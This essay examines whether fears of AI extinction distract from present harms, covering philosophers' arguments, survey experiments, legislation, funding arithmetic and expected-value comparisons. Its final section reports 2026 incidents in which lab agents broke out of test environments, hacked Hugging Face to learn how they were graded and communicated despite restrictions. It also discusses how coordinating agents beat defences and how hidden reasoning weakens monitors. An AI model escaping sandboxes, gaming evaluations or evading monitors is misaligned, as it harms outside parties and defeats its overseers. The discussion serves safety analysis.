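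The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) makes a fuller case in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*. He thinks Bostrom confuses two claims. The first is that if a superintelligence formed the goal of exterminating humanity, people could probably do little to stop it. The second is that progress in AI is likely to produce such a machine. Only the second would justify delaying AI research, and Agar thinks Bostrom's thought experiments support only the first.

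Agar admits that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but he thinks some unsolved problems are more tractable than others. In early 2016 the best electric car travelled 435 kilometres on a charge, and engineers could reasonably expect to reach 600 by continuing to improve batteries in the same ways. Nobody has any idea how to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the past, so it would be foolish to start building cages. Agar compares controlling AI to improving the battery. Computers had mastered chess long before they could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so he expected the ability to act in the world to arrive gradually. He thought the first machines to act on their own would be clumsy, that people would notice and correct their bad behaviour, and that well-behaved machines would restrain the others.

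Carmakers passed 600 kilometres of battery range within about five years. But an intelligent machine, unlike a battery, might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Programmers also cannot simply rewrite "offending lines of code", as Agar proposed, when a system's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. His expectation of early warnings has proved more accurate. In 2026, AI companies found their software agents breaking into outside systems, and had a chance to correct the fault. The same incidents count against his hope that machines would restrain one another, because hundreds of agents took part in the best-known break-in.

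Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, discussed that break-in with the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. He considers extinction by AI about as worrying as an alien landing, and blames science fiction for the fear. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, had already objected that critics often attack film plots, while most serious authors worry about machines that are indifferent to people rather than hostile.

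The comparison with aliens also leaves out that companies are spending heavily to build more capable AI, while nobody is spending money to attract aliens. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a reply to an older comparison, that worrying about dangerous AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to the reply, a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

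A low probability is not enough to dismiss a risk. In 2023, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* replied that, in ordinary risk management, the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it.

It is hard to say which side of that line extinction falls on. In a 2024 essay listed in *At a glance*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the probabilities of extinction by AI too unreliable to inform policy. If they are right, these estimates can't be used to show that the risk is negligible either. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the pathways to catastrophe instead of relying on such estimates, as RAND did with nuclear war, disease and greenhouse gases. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines the steps in the arguments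 of two 2025 works that treat human destruction or obsolescence within a decade as almost certain. One weak step would be enough to refute near-certainty, but showing that the chance is below one in a million would take much more.

### What displacement would look like

Crawford and Calo (2016) made the classic argument, in *Nature*, that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already working in hospitals, courts and police departments. One of their examples is a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It usually worked well, but it recommended sending home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care, and the program learned from those records to classify them as low risk.

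That error could have killed people. Finding it required knowing how the hospital treated asthma, and no theory of superintelligence would have helped. Crawford and Calo therefore recommended what they called social-systems analysis, which considers how a system affects everyone involved at every stage from conception to regulation. People who do this analysis can conclude that nobody should build the system.

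Crawford and Calo made a similar complaint about driverless cars. Commentators had adapted the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, to ask whom a car should hit. Crawford and Calo thought the puzzle offered little guidance on how safe a car should be before it enters traffic, or whether the money spent on driverless cars would do more good in public transport. The Tempe crash supports them, because the Uber car had trouble recognising a woman with a bicycle and never faced a choice between victims.

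Vivid stories are easy to discuss, which may be why they attract more attention than their risks deserve. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the stories about superintelligence but said that being easy to talk about did not make them the greatest risk. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that critics wrongly assume attention is scarce, since work on safe machines can help with both present and future problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the same view, and the claims on both sides can be tested.

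### Experiments with headlines

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

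Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about catastrophic risks from AI, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In May and June they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

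The effects of reading the extinction headlines were as follows. The last column allows for the large number of comparisons.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
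| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 5%, chance alone would make three or four of them look true. Only the fall of 0.42 in May suggests distraction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The published figures for June imply that the true change probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, a range that excludes a fall as large as May's but not a small one. Even after reading about extinction, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

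These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. They are weaker evidence about whether attention to extinction crowds out attention to those harms. The control group read nothing, so reading about extinction did not replace reading about something else. On a front page or in a parliamentary timetable, one subject takes the place of another. Participants could also give every harm a high rating, while a research funder has to divide a limited number of grants. Hoes was careful about this in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

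A separate study suggests that talk of extinction may have too little effect on the public to draw much attention from other problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced sustained public mobilisation. They blame habits of mind such as reluctance to think about death and difficulty imagining exponential growth. Concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. This finding may be out of date, because the study was published in November 2025 and the agent incidents of the following summer brought warnings about extinction to a much wider public.

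### Laws and budgets

The legislative record shows little sign that concern about extinction has displaced practical regulation. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement calling the risk of extinction a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About two weeks later the European Union adopted the Machinery Regulation, which includes rules for machines that learn. Britain hosted an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI that November and passed the Automated Vehicles Act the following May. When the EU later postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, the European Commission said that technical standards were late and companies needed relief.

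At least one example supports the other side. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute thus dropped some of the harms that concern Crawford and Calo to concentrate on more serious dangers. But those dangers included cyberattacks and crime, which are not speculative. A list of laws that passed also leaves out any that nobody proposed because attention was elsewhere.

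Budgets are harder to assess. Suppose fear of extinction raises an amount F for research. A share d of it would otherwise have gone to present harms, and a share s of the new work happens to reduce those harms. The net gain for work on present harms is then

F × (s − d)

Suppose the singularity story attracts £10 million in funding, 30% of which would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. If 20% of the £10 million pays for research that also helps with present harms, work on those harms loses the equivalent of £1 million. If 50% does, it gains the equivalent of £2 million. No published accounts separate the two shares, so the size of any displacement is unknown.

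Some of the money serves both purposes. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for work on extinction risks, jointly funded a programme of up to $20 million on the safety of machine-learning systems. Present harms have also received far more attention since 2016. Crawford and Calo welcomed a small workshop on fairness and accountability in machine learning that year, and the field soon had a large annual conference. But both kinds of research grew along with AI, and fairness research might have grown faster without competition.

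Ideas have moved between the two groups as well. Crawford and Calo mention a "red button" that Google had proposed for stopping an AI system. The research behind it was by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who worked at an Oxford institute that studied threats to human survival. One of their examples was a warehouse robot. It earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors, but it rains half the time, and then somebody has to switch it off and carry it in. Say that carrying is worth 10 points and sorting 6. With half its outdoor work interrupted, the robot earns only

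0.5 × 10 = 5

points by going out, so it learns to stay inside. The stop button has changed what the robot prefers to do, which nobody intended. Orseau and Armstrong showed how some learning systems could avoid this by learning as if the interruptions would not happen. They were thinking about machines that might resist being switched off, but a warehouse engineer has the same problem.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on long-term safety, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person to pick the better clip from each of about 900 pairs of short clips. Developers later used the same method to make chatbots follow instructions, which made the chatbots safer and much easier to sell. Some people who fear extinction regret this because it attracted more money to the race for more capable AI.

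### Eight hundred lives or eight

The reply from stakes accepts that extinction may be very improbable and multiplies by the number of people who would die. Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. A new rule for robots would save 50 lives, which is more than the 41 American deaths that Layne confirmed over 26 years. The other measure would slightly reduce the chance of extinction. With eight billion people alive,

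expected lives saved = 8,000,000,000 × reduction in the probability of extinction

| Reduction in probability | Expected lives saved | Compared with the robot rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 160 times as many |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 16 times as many |
| 1 in 160 million | 50 | The same |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | About a sixth as many |

Somebody should choose the measure if they believe it would reduce the risk by one in ten million, but the robot rule if they believe the figure is one in a billion. The ranking depends entirely on that figure, which nobody has measured and testing can't supply. Showing that a risk is below one in ten million takes about 30 million trials without a failure, by the same formula that gave 275 million miles for a self-driving car. Those trials can't be run, because there is only one human species. For the robot rule, a regulator could at least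 compare injuries before and after it takes effect.

It may even be uncertain whether a measure lowers the risk or raises it. For example, a pause that only careful companies observe might let careless ones take the lead. If a measure has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by one in ten million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected number of lives saved falls from 800 to 80, and at even odds it falls to zero.

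Some philosophers also count the people who will be born if humanity survives. If there will be a trillion of them, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves another 1,000 expected lives, and the extinction measure again ranks above the practical one. If the future population is large enough, it ranks higher however small its effect. Many people take this as a reason to distrust the method, since anyone could use it to reject any practical proposal by assuming a larger future population.

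Agar makes a different comparison, between the risk of extinction and the benefits of AI. He points out that jogging slightly raises the risk of a heart attack that morning, and healthy people sensibly do it anyway. AI might similarly help to treat cancer, so delay has victims too. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year. If delaying AI by one year meant that five million people died who would otherwise have lived, the delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

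5,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 1,600

counting only people alive today. This is a much higher hurdle than the one in 160 million for the robot rule, so a person could consistently support cheap precautions against extinction and oppose a long pause. But a jogger risks only their own life and gets the benefit. People who never agreed to the development of AI would also die if it went wrong.

A government can still divide its money between the problems. The first few researchers on a neglected question often achieve more than the thousandth on a crowded one, so even a funder who is confident about the probabilities may get the best result by supporting some work on each.

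### The practical problem as preparation

Narayanan and Kapoor have developed the claim about preparation most fully. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming a separate species. But Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are a valid worry and he is glad people are researching them.

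Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is that new abilities affect society only after companies have turned them into products, people have learned to use the products, and organisations have changed how they work. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Many of the limits on a machine's power are outside the machine, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A program that became brilliant at designing programs would still need somebody to give it access to a bank account or a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think people should worry less about how fast abilities grow and more about where and how organisations use them.

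Kapoor and Narayanan use a separate argument for safety because, as they acknowledged in May 2026, an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They argue for resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous. They contrast this with trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands altogether. That approach had some success with nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known.

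Kapoor and Narayanan accept some precautions, but they ask for a stronger justification when a government acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. A ban on releasing a powerful model might do all three, while a rule that a factory robot must stop when somebody approaches does none, so the rule needs much less justification. This is a good reason to start with practical measures, but it doesn't show that they will be enough.

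Success in controlling ordinary machines can also increase the danger by making people more willing to use them. If a better monitor cuts the rate of serious failures to a tenth, and the company responds by running a hundred times as many machines, there will be ten times as many serious failures. The company may also give the machines access to things it wouldn't have trusted them with before.

### The agent incidents of 2026

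In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people could control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this did not seem particularly hard or require scientific breakthroughs. Incidents in 2026 tested that view. Software agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted on outside systems without permission while running in what should have been closed test environments. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions.

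The agents pursued a score that left out something people cared about, like a robot arm that knocks over a glass. As in Russell's coffee example, they treated a barrier as one more obstacle to the goal. We don't need to suppose that they wanted freedom to explain this. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it encourages people to imagine a human motive.

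The incidents fit badly with one part of the normal-technology thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. These agents harmed an outside company while still in testing. One could answer that testing agents where they can reach the internet is effectively deploying them. In that case, safety rules have to apply from the laboratory onward, not just once a product goes on sale.

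Cybersecurity specialists mostly blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions, while many AI safety researchers saw a warning about machines whose goals differ from their makers'. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor say both groups have a point. They think known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But they now call control an unsolved problem, though they used to describe it as easy. They say people will be able to control more capable agents only if companies invest enough in better methods.

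The known methods closely resemble those used in a factory. An agent that doesn't need the internet should run on computers that aren't connected to it, just as a factory robot is fenced off from people. An agent that does need the internet should have access only to a short list of approved addresses and the passwords its task requires. Both kinds of agent, like a robot arm, also need a separate monitor that they cannot alter.

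These methods become harder to rely on as the agents improve. Many useful jobs require the internet, so an agent that is completely sealed off may not be worth running. Numbers also favour the agents. If each of 500 agents independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a gap in the defences, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

If the agents can communicate, the one that finds the gap can tell the other 499. A developer who tested a single agent 500 times, starting afresh each time, might see one escape and never learn what a group could do with the gap. Monitors may also become somewhat less useful, because many of them look for warning signs in the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, and safety researchers expect more capable agents to learn to reason without revealing their intentions.

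Alarm about the larger danger did lead to practical work. OpenAI said in August that it had suspended some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic halted some of its tests while it tightened its controls. Both could do so because they still controlled the computers their agents ran on. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, concluded that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are much less afraid, also want new rules. They would make AI companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how the companies are run, because a company in a hurry may skip known safeguards.
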